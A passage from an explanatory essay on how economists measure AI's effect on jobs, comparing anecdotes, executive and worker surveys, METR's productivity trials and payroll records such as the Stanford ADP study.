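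Not all later accounts point to AI. In August 2026 the Boston Fed's contacts said that opportunities for recent graduates had improved from a year earlier, although they were still scarce relative to the number of applicants. AI systems became much more capable over that year, so if they were the main cause of the graduates' trouble, the job market should have got worse. The report draws on contacts in only one District, and stronger demand could have hidden an effect of AI, but it weakens the case for reading the 2025 accounts as the start of a steady decline.

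Brynjolfsson says the Stanford study grew out of "a lot of conflicting anecdotes", which he treated as a reason to examine payroll data.

### What makes an account useful

Transformer's story about a relative of the writer whose employer let AI do her job "worse for free" gives no occupation, employer or date, so nobody can check it. It reached print because of that family connection. But the word "worse" suggests a hypothesis researchers could test, that an employer may accept lower quality to save a salary. A study that measured only the quantity of work would miss this.

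The IT staffing contacts in Minneapolis provide better evidence. Their report has a date and a region, and they deal with many employers. A recruiter also gains little by telling the Fed that clients need fewer people, although one with poor sales might prefer to blame technology. But the contacts name no task that AI has taken over, and the report doesn't give the numbers who agreed and disagreed.

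Suppose a law firm tells a researcher that in March 2026 it stopped giving trainees the first draft of lease summaries, and that it then recruited four trainees instead of the nine it had planned. The researcher can look for the change in the firm's work records, ask to see the original recruitment plan, and find out whether similar firms without the AI software still recruited as planned. The account is even stronger evidence if the firm has nothing to sell and no investors to impress.

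A reporter's account of a law firm would be most useful as evidence if she had picked the firm from a list of all law firms in the state. She would then know how many others she had asked, and the ones that had changed nothing would count as evidence too. A reporter looking for a story about AI has little reason to write about those firms.

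## The case for asking firms and workers directly

Survey researchers start with a list of firms, ask them all the same question, and include the firms where nothing happened in their counts. This addresses the main weakness of anecdotes. Some economists also consider the attribution question a strength of surveys rather than a defect.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit defence of asking directly. The team, from Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond, surveys chief financial officers. They argue that ordinary outcome data probably reflect many economic forces at once, while a direct question lets them "isolate the effect of AI".

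At the invented insurance office that went from 100 workers to 90, payroll records show only the fall of ten. The finance chief also knows that a large client left, because the office lost the revenue, and she may remember whether anyone proposed hiring the trainees who never came. If she answers that AI lowered headcount by 5%, she has already allowed for the client's departure. The researchers are asking the person who knows most about what headcount would have been without AI.

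Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Firm Data on AI* that nobody, including technologists and professional forecasters, knows enough to predict how AI will affect every part of the economy, and that extrapolating from the recent past is risky when the technology changes so fast. But a senior executive is likely to know a good deal about one firm. Yotzov and colleagues therefore ask each executive only about that firm and add up the answers.

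### What finance chiefs reported

The CFO team sent its main questionnaire to a standing panel of finance executives in November and December 2025 and got about 600 responses. By mid-January 2026 it had added more than a hundred from other groups, such as Duke alumni in senior finance jobs. The total was 748 responses in the March 2026 version of the paper and 734 in the May revision. Baslandze and colleagues report in their appendix that about 24% of the panel responded, and 45% of those who had taken part in any survey in the previous two years.

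The key question began "Over the last 12 months, how has your firm's use of AI affected" and listed outcomes that included total employment. Executives chose from bands ranging from a fall of more than 10% to a rise of more than 10%, with "little to no change" in the middle. A second question covered the next 12 months. To calculate averages, the researchers replaced each band with its midpoint, so a fall of 1% to 5% became a fall of 3%. They counted "little to no change" as zero and left out executives who were unsure.

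Since the bands start at 1%, a firm of 10,000 people that cut 50 jobs because of AI would probably tick "little to no change" and count as zero in the average. The paper's main result for 2026, an average of −0.37%, is what you would get if firms employing about one in eight workers expected a fall of 1% to 5% and all the others expected no change, so it doesn't mean that the typical firm expected to shrink by that much.

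The executives reported essentially no effect of AI on employment in 2025. For 2026, the simple average of their forecasts was a 0.1% fall. That average gives a firm with 30 employees as much influence as one with 30,000, so the researchers weighted the answers twice. The first set of weights matched the mix of industries and firm sizes to the Census Bureau's figures for American firms, and the second gave each firm influence in proportion to its 2024 employment. This raised the expected fall to 0.37%, or about 502,000 jobs, because firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.7%, while smaller firms expected a slight gain.

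In the March version, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.70% to −0.01%, so the estimate was barely distinguishable from zero. The revised paper by Baslandze and colleagues keeps the same estimate with a narrower interval, from about 262,000 to 741,000 jobs. Both intervals account for the chance that a different sample of executives would have answered differently, but not for the chance that executives are wrong about the cause.

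A loss of 502,000 jobs over a year is about 42,000 a month, roughly a third of the smallest monthly change that the official payroll survey can distinguish from zero. The team expects an effect this small to be hard to find in aggregate statistics. This is one of the better arguments for asking firms, because a survey can pick up an effect that national totals would hide. More than half of the expected loss is in high-skill services, such as information and professional services, but the steepest expected fall is in finance, at 1.2%.

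The executives also described in their own words which roles AI had replaced or would replace. Half wrote that it would replace none, 44% described some replacement and 6% were unsure. Firms that described replacement expected AI to lower their employment by 0.55% in 2026, while firms that described none expected a rise of 0.22%. The executives' answers were therefore consistent with each other, which random answers would not have been. They named clerical work most often as the kind AI replaces. On average, they expected the share of their staff in routine clerical jobs to fall by about 2.2 percentage points by 2028, and the share in skilled technical jobs to rise by about 1.4 points.

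Their reasons for buying AI don't much resemble the layoff announcements either. On a scale from 0 (not important) to 4 (extremely important), executives whose firms had invested in AI rated production efficiency at 2.9 and lower labour costs at only 2.0. As with the Beige Book, firms have little to gain from AI washing, because the team publishes the answers only in a form that doesn't identify them.

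### Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues, who include the Stanford economists Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives, mostly chief executives and finance directors. They used existing panels run by the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. They see an advantage in the fact that the panels don't pay participants, because people who are not executives often sign up for paid online surveys of executives. By one estimate, the share of impostors is as high as 80%. Staff of the American and British panels also phone new members to check who they are.

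The researchers asked "How has the adoption of artificial intelligence technologies affected the number of employees" in the business over the past three years, then asked the same question about the next three. Respondents had five possible answers, and the researchers counted a small effect (under 5%) as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%.

More than 90% of the firms reported no effect so far, with national shares ranging from 81% in Australia to 95% in Germany. Over three years, executives reported average losses of 0.14% in Britain and 0.09% in the United States, and average gains of 0.07% in Germany and 0.32% in Australia. The average across the four countries was essentially zero.

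The forecasts were more negative. Although 63% of the firms expected no effect over the next three years, 18% expected AI to lower their employment by less than 5%, and 8% expected a larger fall. The average forecast was a 0.7% reduction, which the researchers translate into about 1.75 million fewer jobs in the four countries by 2028. British executives expected a fall of 1.4% and Americans 1.2%.

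The 0.7% figure is a poor guide to the United States. The researchers weighted answers by employment within each country except Australia, but they weighted each country by its number of responses when combining them. Germany, where firms expected a smaller effect, supplied about 2,500 responses, while the whole American panel yields about 1,000 a month. A 1.2% fall in American employment would be about 1.6 million jobs, based on the total of roughly 136 million implied by the CFO paper's figures. That is nearly as many as the estimate for all four countries together.

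The American forecast agrees closely with the CFO survey. A fall of 1.2% over three years is about 0.4% a year if spread evenly, and the CFOs expected a fall of 0.37% in 2026. The surveys used different panels and answer bands, but they aren't fully independent, since the Atlanta Fed helps to run both and the economist Brent Meyer worked on both papers. Even so, two samples of executives could easily have given answers much further apart.

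Some of the British executives who expected AI to reduce employment also said how. They expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more departures. A count of layoffs would miss most of that reduction, but asking firms how much AI changes their total headcount can capture it.

About 3,000 American employees answered the same questions in December 2025 and were more optimistic than the executives, expecting AI to raise employment at their own firms by about 0.5% over three years. Employees may know less than executives about hiring plans but more about how well the tools work. Neither group expected AI to remove a large share of the jobs at their firms.

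### The Census Bureau's 2%

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the largest of the firm surveys, goes to hundreds of thousands of American businesses. The Bureau has twice added a question about the previous six months: "how did the use of Artificial Intelligence affect this business's total employment?" Tabarrok (2026) reports both rounds of answers in *AI and Employment*.

| Round | Increased | Decreased | No change |
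|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to February 2024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 94.6% |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 95.7% |

These percentages mean very different things depending on whether they are shares of all businesses or only of those that use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), by Bureau economists and co-authors, reports that in the second round employment reductions were rare, at 2%, and that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. If the employment percentages covered all firms, about one AI-using firm in nine would have cut jobs because of AI, and about one in four would have either increased or reduced employment.

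The first round almost rules out the possibility that the percentages are shares of all firms. In the winter of 2023 to 2024, 5.4% of respondents said that AI had changed their employment, when only about 5% of firms were using it. If the base were all firms, practically every firm with AI would have had to hire or cut because of it. Some firms might have tried AI during the six months and given it up before the Bureau asked about current use, but there can't have been enough of them to explain the figures. The summary also reports that 66% of "firms" use AI to augment tasks, which makes sense only if "firms" means those that use AI. Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, reads the percentages the same way.

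The 2.0% is almost certainly a share of businesses that use AI. About 0.4% of all American businesses cut employment because of AI, and about 0.8% changed it in either direction.

Between the two rounds, the share of AI users reporting an effect fell from 5.4% to 4.3%, but the share of firms using AI rose from about 5% to 18%. The share of all businesses reporting an effect therefore rose from roughly 0.3% to 0.8%. Part of the rise in use comes from a change of wording. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services" until late 2025, and then about AI "in any business function". Measured use jumped from about 10% to about 18% after the change. The new wording brought in firms that use a chatbot only for email, and such firms would be unlikely to change their headcount.

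The answers give only the direction of a change, so nobody can turn them into a number of jobs. They also work poorly for small businesses, because AI would have to do a quarter of the work in a four-person shop before the owner could cut a job. Tabarrok reports that the answers barely change when larger employers get more weight, which makes this less of a problem.

Among firms that used AI, 10% said it had performed a task an employee used to do, five times the share that reported lower employment. Another 44% said it had supplemented work an employee already did, and 64% had changed nothing about the business in order to use it. Andy Challenger described the same pattern in his human resources story, where software took over a task and the staff stayed. But this may change as AI takes over more tasks. Among firms where it had taken over tasks, the share saying it had taken over a large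 number rose from 2.4% to 7.1% between the two rounds.

Bonney and colleagues also found that firms using AI in more business functions, or investing more in it, were more likely to report that it had reduced their employment. After controlling for both factors, they found no significant link between individual workers' use of AI and job cuts. This is only a correlation, and firms already planning to shrink may have invested more in AI. The pattern fits the CFO survey's finding that the expected cuts are at large firms, and it suggests that widespread chatbot use by workers is a weak sign of coming job losses.

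### Checking the answers against later outcomes

Researchers who rely on these answers have to show that executives are well informed. Baslandze and colleagues compared finance chiefs' year-ahead forecasts of sales, prices, input costs and wages with what the same firms later reported. They averaged the forecasts and the results for each of 14 industries in each year from 2022 to 2025, and the two lined up well across the 56 comparisons for each measure. The panel's sales forecasts also followed sales growth in the whole economy, except during the strong recovery of 2021, which the executives did not foresee.

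Averaging makes the forecasts more accurate, because one executive's excessive optimism cancels out another's excessive pessimism. This is fine for estimating a national total, but the check gives little information about how far to trust any single answer. The four measures also don't include employment, the outcome at issue here.

Yotzov and colleagues compared firms' year-ahead forecasts of their own headcount with the actual change, using panels that go back to 2014 in the United States and 2017 in Britain. In one set of about 40,700 comparisons, a firm that forecast ten percentage points more growth than another grew about 4.7 points more on average. The forecasts are clearly informative, although the actual differences in growth between firms were only about half as large as executives had predicted.

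Firms can also predict their own use of AI, and they seem to be getting better at it. In late 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to a July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis described by TechInformed. In 2023, businesses had expected much faster growth than followed.

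These checks all concern outcomes, so none tests whether firms correctly attribute changes in employment to AI. Suppose a finance chief forecasts that her firm will go from 1,000 employees to 970, and attributes 10 of the 30 lost jobs to AI. A year later the firm has 970 employees. Her headcount forecast was exactly right, and it would have been even if AI had accounted for all 30 lost jobs or none.

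The usual reply is that someone who forecasts her firm's headcount well must understand what determines it. This inference is reasonable but indirect, and economists disagree about how strong it is.

### What workers report about their own use

Surveys of workers mostly ask what respondents do themselves. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks American adults whether and how much they use generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that about 41% used it for work in November 2025, with the strongest growth in the latest quarter.

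At about the same time, the Census Bureau put AI use at 18% and the Atlanta Fed's executive panel put it at 78%. A Federal Reserve (2026) comparison of the three surveys shows that most of this gap comes from what each one counts. The Census figure is a share of firms, most of which are small. The 78% is weighted by employment and covers all kinds of AI, so it approximates the share of workers whose employer uses some AI, perhaps only in a warehouse robot. For generative AI alone, the executives' figure is 54%, which is consistent with 41% of workers using it themselves. Surveys of workers also have problems with definitions. EIG (2026), a think tank, points out that some people use AI without knowing it because it is built into specialised software, and that a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish occasional from constant use.

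Bick, Blandin and Deming also measure time saved by asking people who used generative AI in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. In November 2024, users reported saving 5.4% of their working hours on average, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including nonusers, the saving was about 1.4% of hours.

This question also involves a counterfactual, but a much smaller one than the executives face. A worker has to imagine last week without one tool, and she may well remember how long the same report took before she had it, while an executive has to imagine three years of the whole business without AI, including what its competitors would have done.

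If employers had cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, a saving of 1.4% would have removed about 1.4% of jobs, far more than the executives reported a year later. Some of the gain presumably went into extra work, as with the software developers in the randomised trials, but the survey of use doesn't measure how much.

### Small effects so far

Executives in all three firm surveys reported that AI had almost no effect on employment up to the end of 2025, and Tabarrok subtitled his article on the Census answers "So Far, So Good". These results don't support the view that AI is destroying jobs, though people who distrust anecdotes often group surveys with them as soft evidence for it. An economist who rejects attribution questions as worthless discards some of the most direct evidence that AI has done little to employment so far.

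The surveys don't clearly contradict the 2025 layoff announcements either. The cuts employers blamed on AI that year come to about 0.04% of the jobs the CFO survey represents, and a survey of 734 executives would be unlikely to detect a loss that small.

The forecasts also imply far less unemployment than the 10 to 20% Amodei warned of. If American firms cut employment by the 1.2% their executives expect over three years, and every lost job added one person to the unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise by about one percentage point. But executives can be badly wrong about a technology that changes this quickly, and they answered before the much more capable AI systems of 2026 came out.

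Researchers have continued to survey firms about AI and employment. In March 2026 the Atlanta Fed (2026) asked managers how they expected AI to affect hiring over the next 12 months, with separate questions for workers with and without college degrees. The British panel is the only one of the four with earlier answers about AI and employment, and its executives have become more pessimistic. In early 2025 they expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.8% over three years, and by the following winter they expected a reduction of 1.4%.

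## Whether respondents can know what AI did to employment

The executives who reported almost no effect on employment were judging what AI had caused, and such judgments can contain errors that a larger sample would not correct. Respondents may have no way of knowing the answer, or they may know the facts but misjudge how much AI mattered. They may also shade their answers to please someone or protect themselves, or understand the question differently from the economist who wrote it.

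### Causes that respondents cannot see

In 1946 economists argued about whether employers could report how wages affected their hiring. The labour economist Richard Lester sent questionnaires to manufacturers in the American South, asking what determined how many people they employed. Most pointed to demand for their products and gave wages little weight. Lester concluded in *Shortcomings of Marginal Analysis for Wage-Employment Problems* that the standard theory, in which an employer hires until one more worker costs more than he brings in, described real firms poorly. Fritz Machlup replied the same year in *Marginal Analysis and Empirical Research* that the answers could not refute the theory. He thought a businessman could respond to wages as a driver overtaking a lorry responds to speeds and distances, without being able to put them into numbers.

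A respondent can also report the last step in a chain of causes and miss the earlier ones. If higher wages push up the price of a factory's goods and customers buy less, the owner will honestly say he cut jobs because orders fell. The same can happen with AI. If a translation agency that uses no AI loses a third of its orders because its clients have started using ChatGPT, its owner may well say in a survey that adopting AI had no effect on her headcount, and put the lost jobs down to weak demand.

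Workers usually know less than managers about the reasons for layoffs and hires. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 review for the think tank EIG, calls surveys of workers "poorly suited" to questions about those reasons. A dismissed clerk knows what her manager told her, but she may not know whether the company would have kept her without the software, because she didn't attend the budget meeting.

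Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* reports a poll of 139 Americans who had lost a job in the year to summer 2025. Of these, 14% didn't know whether AI or automation had played a role, and 73% said that AI had nothing to do with it. Many of the 73% presumably couldn't know either. Their answers are the bigger problem, because researchers can set aside the "not sure" responses but can't tell which of the confident ones are guesses.

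Executives know their own hiring plans but have less direct knowledge of how AI affects their staff's work. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week. To learn how it affects their staff, they depend on reports from managers and suppliers, some of whom have an interest in the answer.

### Misjudging the effect of a tool

Someone who sees all the relevant facts can still misjudge the size of an effect. The clearest evidence is a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to do 246 tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the programmer could use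 AI on each task.

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut task time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. Among experts who knew the study's design, those in economics had predicted a 39% reduction and those in machine learning 38%.

The programmers reported how long each task took, so both the wrong answer and the right one came from them. They could report an outcome, such as that a task had taken an hour and a half, but not AI's effect on that time, because nobody does the same task both with and without AI and compares. The coin toss let the researchers estimate that effect.

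Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and no longer found a slowdown. Programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited programmers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand.

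By November 2026 the models had improved so much that METR was comparing one model with another rather than with unaided work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people randomly assigned to use Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6.

A programmer who said in early 2025 that AI made her 20% faster was wrong. If she says the same today, she is probably underestimating the speedup, though she may be judging it the same way. In May 2026 METR knew of no other study that had both recorded people's beliefs about AI's effect on them and measured that effect, so nobody knows whether self-assessment has improved along with the tools.

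Finance chiefs also seem to see larger gains than their own figures support. Baslandze and colleagues asked them how much AI had raised output per worker, and the average answer for 2025 was 1.8%. The researchers then calculated the gain a second way, from the same executives' answers about AI's effect on revenue and on employment:

$$\text{implied productivity gain} = \text{revenue effect} - \text{employment effect}$$

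This gave 0.6%. For 2026 the executives expected a gain of 3.0%, against an implied 1.8%. All of these figures are attribution answers, so the gap shows that the answers disagree but not which of them is wrong.

The executives reported that AI had about zero effect on employment in 2025, so its effect on revenue must have been about 0.6%. But if productivity actually rose by 1.8% while revenue rose by 0.6%, AI must have cut employment by about 1.2%, or some 1.6 million jobs if the sample represented the whole country. An economist could therefore use the same survey to support an estimate of either zero or 1.6 million lost jobs, depending on which two answers she trusted.

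Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably arises because better work takes time to bring in revenue. The gain that executives reported for 2025 equals the gain implied for 2026, as would be expected with a one-year lag, although the 2026 figure is a forecast. The gap remained when the team replaced the midpoint of each answer band with its upper or lower end, so the width of the bands doesn't explain it.

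Chen and Stratton (2026) suggest another explanation in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. Using records of programmers' work at 718 software firms, they found that AI tools raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. When programmers used AI agents, which carry out whole tasks on their own, colleagues spent longer reviewing the code and sent more of it back. A finance chief who hears that her programmers write code faster may be right about that but wrong to assume that the firm produces more per head. Her answer about headcount is probably more reliable than her answer about productivity, since she sets a budget for headcount and may never have to measure productivity.

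Workers' estimates of their own risk look further off. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked Americans for the probability that generative AI would cost them their job within two years. The average answer was 20%, and 25% among people who used it at work. In 2024, workers in a New York Fed survey had put their chance of losing a job for any reason at 13% over one year, not far from the actual rate of 16%. A risk of 13% a year is a risk of about 24% over two years:

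$$1 - 0.87^2 \approx 0.24$$

If both answers were right, AI alone would account for more than four-fifths of the risk of losing a job. People seem to judge the risk of job loss fairly well but badly misjudge the share due to one cause.

Hartley and colleagues conclude that the fears are "not borne out", because they found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs in exposed occupations. This conclusion is a little early, since someone who answered in March 2026 was making a forecast that runs to March 2028, and AI has improved a good deal since they answered. Answers also varied widely. 53% of the people who didn't use AI at work put their risk below 5%, while a minority with very high answers pulled the average up. Fear was higher among people who used AI for more hours a week, and among those who used it for tasks such as programming rather than for drafting. They may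 be learning what the software can do, but they are less able to tell whether their employers will act on it.

### Answers that please or protect

Some respondents know the truth and say something else. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reviewed the evidence on subjective answers in *Do People Mean What They Say?* (2001). A well-known example is that some people who didn't vote tell interviewers they did, because voting makes them look like good citizens. Researchers can check that answer against electoral records, but they have no record that would expose a manager who credits AI with a saving she would have made anyway.

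Bertrand and Mullainathan argued that subjective answers can help predict what people will do, but that economists should be wary of using them as the outcome to be explained. Errors in the answers are likely to vary with the characteristics a researcher wants to study. Suppose finance chiefs at large companies spend their days with investors who admire AI, and so attribute job cuts to it more readily than owners of small firms do. A survey would then show AI cutting more jobs at large firms even if it did not.

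The CFO survey found larger expected cuts at large firms. Baslandze and colleagues give a sensible reason: a large firm has more people doing the same narrow task, so it gains more from automating it. Both explanations predict the same survey answers, so they could be tested against each other with payroll records from large and small firms but not with the survey.

There is little direct evidence that respondents slant their answers this way in surveys about AI and jobs. Managers answering a confidential firm survey have no investors to impress, but they may still want to think well of their own decisions.

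The closest evidence is METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, which ran from February to April. The typical respondent said AI made their work worth between 1.4 and 2 times as much, depending on the question, and METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff corrected their estimates because they knew about the 2025 trial, though it says they may have over-corrected. They may also have felt that a large number would look foolish at the organisation that ran the trial.

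At the other end, seven respondents put the gain at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. This doesn't show whether they were boasting or mistaken.

### Questions that people read differently

Even an informed, careful and honest respondent can interpret a question differently from the researcher who wrote it. This happens even when the question doesn't ask about causes. The Census Bureau's broader wording immediately raised the measured share of firms using AI from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). An estate agent that used AI only to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

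Even the broader question may miss many firms that use AI. The main European survey lists eight AI technologies and asks firms whether they use any of them for any purpose. In Europe, the share of firms that say yes is on average five times the share that use AI in production. If the same ratio held in the United States, where 7% of firms used AI in production in early 2025, about 34% would have used it for some purpose, twice what the Census Bureau measured after it broadened its question. The St. Louis Fed suspects that a list of specific technologies reminds firms of uses they would overlook when asked a general question. If wording can double the measured number of firms that use AI, it probably affects the number that report losing jobs because of AI at least as much.

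METR's survey shows the problem with asking people about AI's effects. The median answer was three times when METR asked how much faster AI made people's work, but the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times when it asked how much more valuable AI made the work. That difference makes sense, because people use AI for quick jobs they wouldn't otherwise have done. But METR also worded the question about value in different ways that should have given roughly the same number, and the answers differed.

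The answer options also affect what people report. Bertrand and Mullainathan describe an experiment in which researchers asked people how much television they watched each day. About twice as many reported more than two and a half hours when the options ran up to higher numbers, apparently because people took the middle of the scale as normal. The CFO survey has "little to no change" in the middle of its scale, so some of the reported zeros may come from executives who weren't sure and chose the middle.

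Respondents' positions affect their answers even when the question is worded identically. In the surveys by Yotzov and colleagues, American executives expected AI to cut jobs at their firms and employees expected it to add them, and the gap of 1.7 percentage points between the two forecasts is larger than either forecast. Employees' optimism also seems to disappear when a survey asks about their own job instead of their firm, since the survey by Hartley and colleagues found a 20% risk of losing it to AI. The two samples were different, but it is hard to see how firms could add jobs because of AI while a fifth of their workers lost theirs to it, unless they hired many new people.

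An ambiguous question can also make a simple headcount unreliable. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and David Card and Alan Krueger telephoned 410 fast-food restaurants there and in neighbouring Pennsylvania before and after the increase. They reported in 1994 that employment in New Jersey had grown relative to Pennsylvania, contrary to what most economists expected. David Neumark and William Wascher then collected payroll records from restaurants in the same areas, and in 2000 they reported that New Jersey employment had fallen by about 4% relative to Pennsylvania. They pointed out that the telephone survey had asked how many people each restaurant employed without specifying whether this meant the current shift, the day or the whole pay period. The survey counts also varied far more than the payroll counts.

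The payroll records didn't settle the matter either. Card and Krueger answered that the fall in employment was concentrated in the part of the sample gathered by a group with ties to the restaurant industry. They found a small effect in the government's employment records, but couldn't distinguish it from zero. Both sides asked restaurants only for numbers of workers and estimated the effect by comparing the two states, and neither asked managers what the minimum wage had done to employment.

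### A poll of 1,250 workers

The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon asked workers about the cause of job losses in a poll he describes in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). Between 30 July and 4 August 2026, the research firm YouGov asked 1,250 employed American adults whether they had "lost a job due to AI" since 2023, giving the automation of their old tasks as an example. About 3% said yes, 95% said no, and between 3% and 4% weren't sure.

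Three per cent of 1,250 is about 38 people. If YouGov had drawn them at random, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{1250}} \approx 0.0048$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 4%. Roughly 160 million Americans have a job, so 3% of them is 4.8 million people, and the interval runs from about 3.3 million to 6.3 million.

Dixon's figure of 4.8 million is 23 times Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 announced AI layoffs since May 2023, but it isn't absurd, because most layoffs are never announced. At the July 2026 rate of 1.7 million a month, American employers would have made about 73 million layoffs and discharges between January 2023 and July 2026, and Dixon's figure would be about 7% of them. Employers cited AI for 4.5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025.

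A bigger worry is that very few wrong answers could produce the whole result. Suppose AI really cost 1% of these workers a job, and nine in ten of them say so. Suppose also that 2% of everyone else says yes by mistake, because they misread the question, clicked carelessly or blamed AI for a layoff with another cause. The poll would then show

$$0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.02 \approx 0.029$$

or about 3%, and more than two-thirds of the people behind it would be wrong. The true total would be 1.6 million. An error rate of 2% isn't far-fetched. METR discarded 10 of the 359 responses to its own survey, about 3%, because the answers were contradictory or impossible. The confidence interval takes no account of such errors.

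A British survey by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, found nearly the same share. Eastern Eye reported that 4% of workers in it believed they had already lost work because of AI. The two countries have similar economies, so they could well have similar rates of job loss, but they could also have similar rates of mistaken answers.

Dixon's poll covers only people who had a job in the summer of 2026, so it shows how many employed people say they once lost a job to AI, but not how many were still out of work because of it. Verasight's poll suggests how many unemployed people are missing. If 13% of the 3.2 million people who were unemployed in October after losing a job or finishing a temporary one blamed AI, as in Verasight's sample, they would add about 400,000, less than a tenth of Dixon's total. This estimate is rough at best, since the 13% represents about 18 people,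 and only 4% said that AI had replaced their role outright. Nobody has a comparable figure for people who stopped looking for work, and graduates who were never hired can't report losing a job.

Because of the same gap, Dixon's poll can't show that AI created more jobs than it destroyed. About 6% of respondents said they had landed a job that didn't exist before AI, twice as many as said they had lost a job to AI. But everyone with such a new job could be in the poll, while many people who lost a job could not, because they are out of work. A further 9% credited AI with a promotion, but the question gave "your AI skills" as an example, which makes it pleasant to answer yes.

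Dixon himself notes that workers can't easily know whether AI was to blame, that they had chosen to join YouGov's panel, and that none of them was jobless. His result still counts against the idea that AI has already put a large share of Americans out of work, because even a poll likely to pick up false positives found only 3%. It is of very little use in determining whether the true figure is one million or five million.

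### Asking early and asking for facts

Goldschlag defends self-assessment by arguing that it works best while a technology is new. A firm that has just adopted AI can see what changed. Once it has also retrained people, bought other software and reorganised departments to suit, it can't easily tell whether headcount fell because of AI or because of those other changes. At the insurance office, the manager may know in the first months that software now drafts the letters and that she didn't replace the clerk who left. Three years later, after the office has merged two departments and installed a new claims system, she would have to guess at AI's effect on headcount. If Goldschlag is right, the answers firms gave in 2025 and 2026 are among the most reliable they will ever give, and economists should collect more now.

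Surveying people early in AI adoption does not prevent the error that METR measured. Only 44% of the programmers in its trial had used the main AI tool before, and the group still misjudged the tool's effect. Effects are also small early on, so a modest mistake can be as large as the effect itself. Goldschlag's argument is stronger for decisions that respondents remember making than for percentages they have to work out.

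Respondents do well on questions about recent facts and their own plans, such as how long a task took, how many people the firm employs or how many it expects to employ next year. They can probably also explain a decision they made themselves recently. They do badly when asked to estimate the size of AI's effect across a whole firm over several years, or to explain someone else's decision. METR recommends that companies define exactly what they want to measure and ask managers instead of individual staff. It also wants to survey the same people repeatedly to compare their forecasts with their later answers.

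It would be better to ask the insurance manager whether she filled her last vacancy and, if not, who or what does the work now. She can answer from memory, and an economist can check most of her answer against the payroll. If she says that software does the work, he still doesn't know whether she would have filled the post without it, since the office had also lost a client. But he has a decision about one job, with a date, and he can compare it with what similar offices without the software did about their vacancies.

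## The case for payroll and administrative records

An interviewer would need months to learn how similar offices handled their vacancies, but a payroll company already has monthly records of who worked at each one. The Stanford payroll study uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, which handles pay for about one in six American workers (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026).

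Firms keep payroll records in order to pay people. An insurance manager doesn't have to remember how many clerks she had in March 2023, and she can't leave one off to make the office look more modern, because that clerk would go unpaid and complain. The records don't show why a clerk left or why nobody replaced him. Supporters of these records see this as an advantage, because nobody can distort a reason that isn't recorded, but they then have to infer the cause by comparing groups.

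The files are also large enough to study narrow groups. If an occupation has 200,000 people in their early twenties, the official household survey reaches about 90 of them. The Stanford researchers' sample held about 4.6 million workers in November 2022, or roughly one American job in 35. If ADP's clients were typical employers, it would include about 5,800 of the same group. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so it would be about an eighth as large as in the household survey. But ADP's clients aren't quite typical, and a bigger sample doesn't correct that. The sample has too many large firms and manufacturers and very few firms with under ten employees.

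### The design of the Stanford study

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) look for groups of workers whom AI might affect before others. They published the first version in August 2025 and revised it in August 2026 with payroll data through June of that year.

They start by scoring each occupation's exposure to AI. Chandar (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Trends*, lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed. The main scores are from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who used the official American list of tasks for each occupation and had OpenAI's model GPT-4 rate whether such software could at least halve the time a task takes. A task counts fully if a chatbot alone would be enough, and half if it would need further software built around the chatbot. An occupation with ten tasks, four of the full kind and two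 of the half kind, would score roughly

$$\frac{4 + 0.5 \times 2}{10} = 0.5$$

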